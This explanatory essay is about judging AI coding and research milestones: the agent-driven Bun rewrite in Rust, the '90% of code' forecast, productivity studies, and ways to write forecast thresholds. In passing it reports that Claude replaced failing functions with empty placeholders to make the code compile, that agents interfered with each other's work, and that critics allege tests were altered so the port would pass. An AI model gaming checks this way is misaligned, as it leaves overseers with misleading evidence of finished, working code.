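*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents rewrote Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. The Zig version had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The computation before the merge would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

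Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of its model Claude Fable 5, so Anthropic had a commercial interest in the project's success. But his account is more informative than most such stories because it describes false starts and bugs, and because outsiders can inspect the code.

#### What the agents and the engineer did

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. He then tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

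He ran about 50 automated workflows in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In a typical workflow, one agent did a piece of work, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. Up to 64 agents worked at once. They translated the files, fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, got Bun's individual commands to run, and finally worked through the failing tests.

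Sumner had to correct the agents. Two minutes into the full translation, some ran commands that interfered with other agents' work. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders. Sumner changed the instructions each time, and spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and adjusting their workflows.

Sumner couldn't have read all the code. The final change added 1,009,272 lines, and reading them all would have meant getting through about 150 lines a minute for ten hours a day. He says he read a lot of the code alongside the Zig original, and otherwise checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies.

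#### What the tests proved

Sumner merged the port on 14 May, once it had passed Bun's full test suite on all six supported platforms. On one version of Linux, the suite contained 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, so the same suite could check both the Zig and the Rust version. Sumner says he confirmed that the tests were running and that nobody had skipped or deleted any.

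This is stronger evidence than a pass on SWE-bench, because it covers a whole program. But the model can't see SWE-bench's tests, while the agents working on Bun could see which tests failed and kept revising the code until they passed. That is a normal way to build software, but it makes the final pass rate less informative about behaviour the tests don't cover.

Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch news report from May, reports critics' claims that some tests were changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner's statement about skipped and deleted tests doesn't rule this out. But some changes would have been reasonable. For example, one test required Bun to give an error on data nested 25,000 levels deep, but the new version used less memory and could read the data.

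Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, raises a more fundamental objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He points out that the same tests had failed to catch the many bugs in the old version, so he doubts that they could guarantee a million lines of code that people had mostly not reviewed. He isn't a neutral observer, since Bun had just abandoned his language, but his argument is sound, because the tests could show that the new program matched the old one in the cases they checked but could show little about other cases.

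The old code partly answers this objection, because the agents were closely copying a working program and could check it for behaviour that no test covered. That also limits what the project proves about AI coding in general, since a team building a new product doesn't have a finished version to copy or a million checks already written. Paul Dix, a programmer quoted by Willison (2026), acknowledges that the agents had something to compare against but thinks calling the port easy undersells it. He argues that AI can produce very complex software wherever people can build a good way of verifying it. For many projects, building that verification may be a large part of the work.

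### What happened after the merge

Anthropic put the port into Claude Code on 17 June. Sumner reports that the tool started 10% faster on Linux but that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". In July, Willison, an independent programmer, examined the copy of Claude Code on his own computer and found an unreleased version of Bun containing the names of 563 Rust files. His check supports the claim that the port was in real use, but it can't show how often the port failed.

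Prisma, a company that makes database tools, ran a preview of the Rust version on its hosting service. The old version leaked memory, and its database connections stopped working when a paused server resumed. Prisma used the same script to test both versions for the leak, and one of its engineers told Sumner that the Rust version handled both problems perfectly. This is useful outside evidence, but Prisma was testing for failures it already knew about, and Sumner chose to quote a satisfied customer.

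#### Bugs in the new version

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one. His team had fixed them all. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Rust ran a line in the version of Bun meant for developers but left it out of the version meant for users, so web pages sometimes failed to update after a programmer edited them. In another, an agent had left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed.

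Nineteen regressions is about one for every 28,000 lines of the original code, but the count includes only bugs that people had found and reported within two months. We can't tell whether this is a good result without a comparable port by human programmers.

The first stable release came on 20 August, 98 days after the merge. The announcement, *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), claimed fixes for more than 2,900 issues and introduced many new features. About two days earlier, Piirainen, a long-time user, had complained in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* about repeatedly missed release dates and the longest gap between stable versions since 2022. The delay doesn't prove that the port was bad, because the team was adding features at the same time. But although the port took 11 days to pass the tests, users who wanted a stable version had to wait much longer.

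Two weeks later, version 1.4.1 fixed at least 14 further regressions that Bun traced to version 1.4.0. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early, and some addresses on private networks stopped working. The release notes don't attribute any of these bugs to the port, and the new features could have caused them. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced another 166 fixes in October, but such totals mix old bugs with new ones.

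To judge how well the agents' code has lasted, a researcher would have to trace each later bug to the change that caused it and compare the rate of such bugs with that for human-written changes. Neither the release notes nor the users' reports contain this analysis. They show that the port works well enough for widespread use, and that passing every test didn't prevent bugs that affected users.

### Which threshold the port met

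The port is best described as supervised use. The table applies the five thresholds to the coding agents, not to Bun, because the question is how reliably the agents write software.

| Threshold | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Selected demonstration | Met | Anthropic's own employee chose the project and published the result |
| Benchmark result | Met, by Bun's own standard | The port passed the full test suite, which the agents could use while working |
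| Supervised use | Met | The agents did real work while Sumner monitored them, corrected their instructions and decided when to merge |
| Limited unsupervised service | Not shown | An engineer was involved throughout |
| General reliable use | Not shown | This was one port of one program |

This was more than a demonstration, since Anthropic and Prisma put the result into products that people use. Sumner did supervise the agents and sometimes stopped them from doing something useless or destructive, but his supervision was much lighter than that of a programmer who reads each proposed change. A forecast about "AI writing code under human supervision" should specify whether a person has to read the code or only monitor the process.

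The date also depends on which event a forecaster means. "AI will port a major program to another language" came true on 14 May if merging is enough, on 17 June if the result has to be in a released product, and on 20 August if it has to be in a stable release of Bun itself.

Bun's later development may be closer to unsupervised work. In August, Sumner said that most of the project's pull requests came from "Claude prompting Claude". Piirainen counted 15,800 commits, or saved changes, by Bun's automated account in a month, compared with 790 by Sumner. He also counted more than 5,000 pull requests waiting for a decision. These numbers measure how much the agents propose, but not how much of it enters Bun without a person reading it. That share, along with the rate of later bugs, would determine whether the agents have met the threshold for limited unsupervised service.

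## Forecasts that AI would write most code, and companies' reports of success

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code. He predicted AI's share of the code rather than the completion of a particular job, such as porting a major program, so anyone checking the forecast has to decide which code to count.

### What Amodei said

Asked about jobs at a public event on 10 March, Amodei described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He was less sure about the months after that, saying that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

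He also expected that programmers would, for a while, still have to specify what a program should do, make the main design decisions, fit the new code to existing code and judge whether the design was secure. He thought AI would eventually do these things too, but not by the time he expected it to be writing 90% of code. His forecast could therefore come true while programmers still supervised the AI.

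The forecast had a number and a deadline of 10 September 2025, but "the code" could mean all code in the world, code at leading technology companies or code at Anthropic.

### The verdicts when it fell due

Shortly after the six months ended, The Information, a technology news site, asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, how the forecast had turned out. Claude graded it "F" and, citing industry surveys, estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20–25% of the code that went into production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but nobody seems to have argued that the true worldwide share of AI-written code was close to 90%.

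Amodei judged the forecast by a narrower standard. In September he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. The next month he told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Headlines such as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* omit that qualification.

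Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published that October by an AI safety organisation, disputes his verdict. It draws partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, and its estimates depend on what is counted:

- *Merged code across the company:* AI wrote about 50% of the lines.
- *Merged code on some teams:* AI wrote about 90%, but these teams were a minority.
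- *All useful code, including scripts that someone runs once:* AI's share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, though this is hard to measure.

Redwood Research chose to count merged code because that is what most people mean by the code an engineer has written. It would also count code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, if it was a kind employees sometimes write. Under these rules, the forecast was wrong.

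Amodei didn't give a probability, but Redwood Research suggests that "three to six months" implies about a 65% chance within six months. His squared error would then be 0.42 if only merged code counts and perhaps 0.12 if all useful code counts. The second score is reasonable only if a forecaster says in advance that throwaway scripts count.

### What companies count

The table shows how much the reported share depends on the measure.

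| Code counted | Date | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Google: characters accepted from suggestions, as a share of those accepted or typed | June 2024 | 50% |
| Google: "all new code", method not stated | October 2024 | More than 25% |
| Anthropic: merged lines, as estimated by Redwood Research | October 2025 | About 50% |
| GitHub: commits by one tool, Claude Code | February 2026 | About 4% |
| Google: "all new code", method not stated | April 2026 | 75% |
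| Anthropic: lines merged to production | May 2026 | More than 80% |
| Anthropic: code including scripts and experiments, as estimated by its leaders | By June 2026 | 90% or more |

Google's two figures for 2024 show the problem most clearly. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, measured how much code engineers wrote with automatic completion, which suggests the next few words or lines as they type. If $A$ is the number of characters accepted from AI suggestions and $T$ the number typed by hand, AI's share is

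$$\frac{A}{A+T}$$

The formula leaves out pasted text. If an engineer accepts 300 characters of AI suggestions, types 300 and pastes 400, AI's share is 50% by the formula, but the accepted suggestions are 30% of everything the engineer added.

Less than five months later, Fortune (2024) reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had said AI produced more than a quarter of all new code at the company. AI's contribution is unlikely to have halved in that time, so the two figures almost certainly measure different things. A forecast that AI would write half of Google's code by the end of 2024 would have been right by the earlier measure and probably wrong by Pichai's.

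#### Google's 75% and Anthropic's 80%

In *Cloud Next ‘26*, Pichai (2026) announced in April that 75% of new code at Google was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. He didn't say whether Google was counting characters, lines or whole changes, or whether a suggestion still counts as AI-generated when an engineer rewrites half of it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines Anthropic merged to production in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code's preview in February 2025. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its records don't identify all of Claude's work. The remaining lines also include code that other programs generated automatically, so people wrote only some of them.

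Another of Anthropic's figures supports this. The typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. If people wrote 20% of those lines, each engineer would be writing 1.6 times as much by hand as before (0.2 × 8), which seems unlikely. Claude's share would have to be 87.5% for the amount of hand-written code to have stayed level. This check is rough, because it combines a company-wide share with a figure for the typical engineer, but it suggests that Amodei's forecast had come true or nearly come true at Anthropic by about 14 months after he made it. Redwood Research had expected it to take nine to fifteen months.

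Some people reached that point sooner. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two months. But he leads the team that makes the tool, so his experience is weak evidence about other programmers.

Neither Google nor Anthropic has published the data needed to check its figure, and both sell AI coding tools. Google's 75% and Anthropic's 80% may measure different things, so they shouldn't be used to rank the companies.

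#### What people still review

Pichai's figure includes only code that engineers approved. He doesn't say how closely they read it. He describes engineers directing "fully autonomous digital task forces". At Anthropic, engineers direct Claude and review what it writes, and an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change before it can be merged. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck because there is so much more code.

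The automated reviewer is useful but can't yet be relied on alone. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website. People had missed all of these bugs.

### Whether a high share means the work is done

If AI writes 90% of code, total output may have risen tenfold or not at all. It has risen tenfold if programmers write as much by hand as before, and hasn't changed if they write a tenth as much. Even a tenfold rise may not be worth much, because AI makes it cheap to produce code that nobody would have paid a programmer to write.

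This helps to explain why people who agree that AI writes a lot of code disagree about how much that helps. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Amodei said that teams were roughly ten times more productive. He also said that a company whose code is 90% AI-written usually needs just as many engineers. Redwood Research guessed that having AI write 90% of the code would make engineers less than twice as productive. Anthropic calls its eightfold rise in lines of code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In March 2026 it polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

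#### METR's trial in 2025

Programmers' own estimates can be badly wrong. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, showed this in a randomised trial for METR. It worked as follows:

1. They recruited 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average.
2. The developers listed real tasks from those projects and estimated how long each would take with and without AI.
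3. The researchers assigned each task at random to allow or forbid AI. When they allowed it, the developers could use any tool, and mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
4. The developers recorded their screens, submitted their work for the usual review and reported the time they had spent, including any later corrections.

The trial covered 246 tasks averaging two hours. The developers defined the tasks beforehand, so a longer program or more small changes couldn't count as extra output.

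Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted larger reductions, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The setting also made it hard for AI to help, because the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers already knew them well. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to other programmers or later models.

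The slowdown result is out of date because the models in the trial are well over a year old. But the developers' mistake about their own speed is still a good reason to distrust surveys, and Anthropic cites METR's research on such overestimates in a note to its own poll.

#### Why the follow-up couldn't settle it

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools and recruiting ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original developers and 4% less for the new ones. The confidence intervals for the change in time were −38% to +9% and −15% to +9% respectively, so both include no effect.

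The trial probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Another finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others ran several agents at once, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken.

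METR concluded that its estimates were unreliable and probably too low, and that AI was likely speeding up developers more than it had a year earlier. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. Using assumptions that deliberately favoured a large effect, it estimated a speedup of about 20%, compared with 6% in METR's data. That is far below the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported, but those staff had better models and chose how to use them.

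#### More changes and less human review

Field studies follow programmers in their ordinary work, so participants don't have to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied developers at a company with a "2x" mandate. Pull request volume rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, and by the end AI wrote about 90% of pull requests. Something close to Amodei's forecast therefore came true at this company too, though measured in pull requests instead of lines of code.

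The number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to review. The company kept up by reviewing less of the code by hand. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

About a third of the pull requests therefore had no human review. For those that merged, the company had gone beyond ordinary supervised use, although developers still set the tasks. AI-written pull requests merged at the same rate as others, after allowing for the author, month and size of the change. The equal merge rate is weaker evidence of quality than it looks, because METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that passed automatic tests, and people at this company were checking a smaller share of the work. The AI-written pull requests that people did review took about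 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging.

#### More code and a few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined whether the extra code reached users. They combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with records of their AI use, then compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not.

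| Measure | Cumulative increase |
|---|---|
| Commits, with automatic completion | 40% |
| Commits, after adding interactive agents | 140% |
| Commits, after adding autonomous agents | 180% |
| Projects, at the same stage | 50% |
| Releases, at the same stage | 30% |

In the same study, the latest tools produced 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases (Quartz, 2026). AI's effect therefore looks much larger when measured in lines of code, as in Anthropic's 80% figure, than in releases. App stores also gained a moderate number of new apps, but total app use didn't rise.

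Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the human work that a release still needs. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula shows how tight this limit is. Suppose output $Y$ depends equally on AI effort $A$ and human effort $H$, and each starts at 1:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

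The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If AI effort rises by 180%, to 2.8, and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by just 26%. The equal weights are an assumption made for this example, which shows how a very large rise in coding can produce a small rise in finished software.

This wasn't a randomised trial, so developers who adopted AI may have differed from the others in ways the matching missed. The number of releases also doesn't measure their quality. But the results fit Amodei's original qualification, because the tasks he expected programmers to keep are the ones that could delay a release.

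### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set his company a more ambitious goal than having AI write a given share of code. *OpenAI's Plan* (Harvey, 2025) reported that Altman wanted an "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. Interns vary a great deal, so "intern-level" doesn't specify which tasks the system must do, how often it must succeed or how much help it may have.

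On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows human help but doesn't specify a success rate.

#### What OpenAI measured

As evidence, OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an agent running) for every human workday, and that the median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at public prices. It also says researchers were running more experiments and asking colleagues for less technical help, and that one team had stopped holding help sessions.

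None of this shows that the agents did what an intern does. An agent that runs for eight hours and produces nothing useful still adds a full agent-workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly says that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives its agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The rise in experiments is also hard to interpret because OpenAI had much more computing power than in 2025.

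Success rates are more relevant. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed researchers' requests and to estimate how long each request would have taken a person. It left out requests whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed a human to intervene at least once.

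Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its employees' most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, counting a session as a success only if Claude needed no corrections. Both companies use an AI model to judge success. However, if an agent finishes a task after a researcher corrects it, the task can count as a success at OpenAI but not at Anthropic.

#### Whether the goal was met

OpenAI's claim is reasonable if "intern" means someone who works under supervision. Human interns need correcting too, and a system that needs occasional intervention can still save a researcher most of a day. The definition requires human direction, so the interventions don't contradict it. OpenAI itself published the intervention rate and said that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

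But Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published its own assessment of the result. Without a required success rate, a few successes on multi-day tasks could be enough to say that the system "can" do them. That would be closer to a selected demonstration than to an intern who is useful every week.

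Task length is a more serious problem. The definition includes work that would take a few days, but the intervention rate OpenAI highlights is for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents usually do worse as tasks get longer, so success on these tasks doesn't establish that they can handle work that takes days.

The evidence best supports the conclusion that OpenAI had reached supervised use of agents for well-defined research tasks lasting up to a day. It may also have done so for longer tasks, but the figures it highlights don't establish this. Over the months OpenAI measured, the agents did not meet a stricter milestone, such as completing most one-day research tasks without help. More than half of their successes needed an intervention, so they completed fewer than half of the tasks unaided, whatever their overall success rate.

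## Choosing a threshold and writing it into a forecast

Altman's phrase "intern-level research assistant" left OpenAI free to choose the threshold afterwards. A forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing one in advance. Researchers disagree about which threshold is best, largely because they want forecasts for different purposes.

### Feasibility as a measure of progress

Deployment depends on law, price and demand as well as technology, which is the main reason to ask about feasibility instead, as the 2016 survey did. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this example in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, to show how slowly institutions can change. It also shows that the equipment in use may be a poor guide to what engineers can build.

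Demonstrations also give earlier warning. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich, 33 years before Waymo opened driverless rides to the public. A city planner who took the talk seriously would have had plenty of time to prepare, but might have spent decades preparing for cars that weren't yet available.

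A demonstration doesn't show how long reliable deployment will take. In an interview published by Luckbox, Brooks said that, as a rule of thumb, it's too early for a practical product if there was no laboratory demonstration 30 years ago. Driving fits that rule, and he thinks even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread. When a reader suggested that generative AI might be shortening these periods, Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake. But some AI tools have clearly spread faster. Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code 15 months after the preview of Claude Code, although Anthropic is unusually keen to use its own product.

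### Deployment as a measure of usefulness

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for judging AI by its use. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its economic effects to take decades. They distinguish between inventing a method (such as the large language model), turning it into a product, a person or company deciding to adopt the product, and the product spreading through society. Benchmarks measure progress in methods, and they think people often mistake this for progress in the later stages.

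In his slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives a coding example in which the language model is the method, an AI code editor is the product, and people making simple apps for themselves is early adoption. A benchmark can measure the model, but researchers have to watch programmers use the editor to find out whether it is useful.

#### Reliability as part of the ability

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "capability-reliability gap" that has kept AI agents from taking over real tasks. One of their examples is a tool that the hospital software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed very accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

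One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This was a good clue in the test data because doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat sepsis, but it couldn't help a doctor who hadn't yet noticed the illness. Someone who used the test result to declare that "AI can predict sepsis" would have been wrong about what the tool could do, not just about when hospitals would buy it.

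#### Economic effects follow use

Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings and working methods. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar gap between having AI and relying on it. By one estimate, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. A forecast about the number of users could have come true long before a forecast about the share of working hours.

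Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise forecasting sites for choosing milestones mainly because they're easy to judge. A Metaculus question on "human-machine intelligence parity" depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave parity a 95% chance by 2040, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this means little because exam results are a weak guide to professional work. They would instead build the product and test it with professionals in realistic conditions. Such a study takes much longer than marking an exam, which is probably why question writers prefer exams.

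#### What the critics say

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. The group argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, although the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may hold long meetings before buying a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

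These figures don't show how often people used AI or how much it helped, and the doctors could check its advice, so the figures are evidence of supervised use, not of reliability. But they show that a forecaster who counts only officially approved systems could miss most of the ways people are using AI.

AI Futures Project also expects a few users to matter far more than the rest, especially AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. A laboratory can use its newest model as soon as it exists, so slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't stop it from automating its own research. Someone worried about that possibility has little reason to wait for widespread, reliable use before counting a milestone as reached.

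People can agree with the argument about thresholds and still expect AI to have enormous effects. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's points about benchmarks, reliability and slow adoption, but thinks they understate AI's impact.

In their joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), the two main camps agree that AI systems could outscore the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They also wouldn't be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI systems still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but wouldn't book a flight to London by accident. The *AI 2027* team thinks developers will probably fix such flaws within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. A forecast based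 on benchmarks can't settle that disagreement, because both sides allow for high scores.

### When a low success rate is enough

Requiring reliability makes sense when someone needs the system to work every time, but an attacker may need it to work only once. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that a model completed a simulated attack on a computer network in three of ten attempts. That success rate would be far too low for a taxi, but it is alarming in a tool that criminals could run repeatedly.

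If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of five will succeed 83% of the time. Ten attempts are too few to measure the rate well, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 7%. Even at 7%, an attacker with ten tries would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

The break-even rule for using a translation applies here too. If an attacker loses 1% as much from a failed attack as they gain from a successful one, attacking is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above about 1%. The loss may be larger, because a failed attempt can alert defenders, who may then block the next one. A simulation may also be easier to attack than a real network, particularly if nobody responds to its alarms. So the result doesn't prove that the model could break into a well-defended company, but it gives defenders a good reason to act before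 anyone has shown that it can do so reliably.

### Starting from the decision

The threshold should follow from the decision the forecast is meant to inform. The examples below are invented, but the decisions in them are common.

| Decision | What the forecast should ask about |
|---|---|
| When a security team should strengthen its network | Any success in repeated attacks on a realistic network |
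| Which unsolved problems a research funder should support | Success on new problems, with every attempt reported |
| Whether a hospital can stop checking translated instructions | The rate of harmful errors in its own documents with no reviewer |
| When a city should start retraining taxi drivers | The share of rides without a driver, and their price |

The hospital and the security team can reasonably use very different thresholds for the same AI model because a mistake in timing affects them differently. A hospital may harm patients if it moves too early, but if it waits too long it does some unnecessary checking. For the security team, waiting too long is more dangerous than acting too early.

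This also explains much of the dispute over *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor look for widespread use because they want to know when AI will change the economy. AI Futures Project wants to know when a laboratory could automate its own research, which might happen while most companies still work the old way. They need to ask separate questions and don't have to agree on a single definition of success.

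### What to write down

A usable forecasting question has to state seven things:

- *Success rate:* Specify how many attempts must succeed and which attempts count. "At least 95 of 100 consecutive attempts" prevents the developer from choosing the best ones. Set a separate limit for severe failures.
- *Conditions:* List the places, weather and kinds of task, and say who chooses them. A developer who picks the test route can avoid every difficult junction.
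- *Human help:* Cover help before, during and after the task. Answering a car's question, driving it remotely and towing it away are different kinds of help, so say which ones are acceptable.
- *Cost:* Give a price or compare it with the cost of human work, and include the wages of anyone who helps. Otherwise a company could meet the threshold with a service it sells at a huge loss.
- *Scale:* Give a minimum number of customers, trips or completed tasks. The number has to be large enough to measure the success rate.
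- *Judge:* Name the person or body that will decide, the evidence it will use and what happens if that evidence is missing. A company shouldn't be the only judge of its own product.
- *Date:* Give one deadline for the event and a later one for the evidence. Google didn't announce its 2015 ride with a blind passenger until more than a year later, so a question that closed at the end of 2015 would have wrongly resolved as "no".

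Longer rules can cause a question to resolve on a technicality that nobody cares about. A sentence explaining the question's purpose helps the judge decide cases the rules don't cover. If people need the forecast for several purposes, several short questions are better than one with a compromise threshold.

#### Three questions about driving

"AI can drive a car" could become the three questions below. They share these rules:

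A *driverless trip* carries a passenger between two addresses on public roads in the United States. Nobody in the car can take over, and nobody outside it steers, accelerates or brakes. Remote staff may answer queries the car sends. The trip must take place between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030, and the evidence must be public by 30 June 2031. A named judge with no financial interest in the industry decides the outcome using regulators' records, company data and independent witnesses, and answers "no" if the evidence is insufficient.

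1. *Demonstration:* Will a car complete at least one driverless trip of five miles or more on snow-covered roads, between addresses that its developer didn't choose?
2. *City service:* Will one company complete at least a million driverless trips for paying members of the public in one metropolitan area within 12 months, including at least 1,000 that meet the conditions of the demonstration question? At least 99.9% of the trips it accepts must end as driverless trips. Its cars must have fewer police-reported injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the area, and its average fare must be no higher than that of a taxi with a driver.
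3. *General service:* Will one company meet the city conditions and, in the same 12 months, offer driverless trips in all 50 of the largest US metropolitan areas, with the same completion rate, safety and fares? It must serve every public road, in all weather in which human-driven taxis operate, and its cars may ask for advice no more than once per 10,000 miles.

The minimum is a million trips partly to make the safety condition meaningful. At five miles per trip, the cars would drive about five million miles. At the rate in Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have around 13 police-reported injury crashes over that distance, so a much safer fleet would stand out. Over 100,000 trips, human drivers would have only about one such crash, and luck could easily decide the result.

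The demonstration question deliberately lets a company pick its best day, because someone planning for winter traffic might want to know as soon as one car can handle it. The city question is more useful to an investor, and the general question to someone who thinks AI will make human driving unnecessary.

#### Ordering the probabilities

Call the events $D$ for the demonstration, $C$ for the city service and $G$ for the general service. Any general service would also satisfy the city question, and any city service would include a trip that satisfies the demonstration question. The probabilities must therefore obey

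$$P(G) \le P(C) \le P(D)$$

A forecaster can make sure of this by estimating each step on the assumption that the previous one happens:

$$P(G) = P(D)\times P(C\mid D)\times P(G\mid C)$$

Suppose someone gives the demonstration a 96% chance, the city service a 50% chance if the demonstration happens, and the general service a 10% chance if the city service happens. The overall probabilities of the three milestones are then 96%, 48% and 4.8%.

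Getting the order wrong always costs accuracy. Suppose a forecaster gives the city service 30% and the general service 40%. Replacing both with 35% would improve the average Brier score for the two questions whatever happened:

| Outcome | With 30% and 40% | With 35% for both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither service | 0.125 | 0.1225 |
| City service only | 0.325 | 0.2725 |
| Both services | 0.425 | 0.4225 |

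The order of $P(D)$ and $P(C)$ depends on the wording and deadlines of the questions. If the demonstration question required an official test organised by the judge, a company could open a service without ever taking the test, and $P(C)$ could be higher than $P(D)$. A city service by 2040 could also easily be more likely than a demonstration by 2027.

### Brooks's three dates for a home robot

Brooks used a simpler version of this method in 2018. He imagined a robot that could get around "just about any US home", including its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture, and gave a separate earliest date for each stage:

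| Stage | Not before |
|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | 2026 |
| Expensive product | 2030 |
| Affordable product | 2035 |

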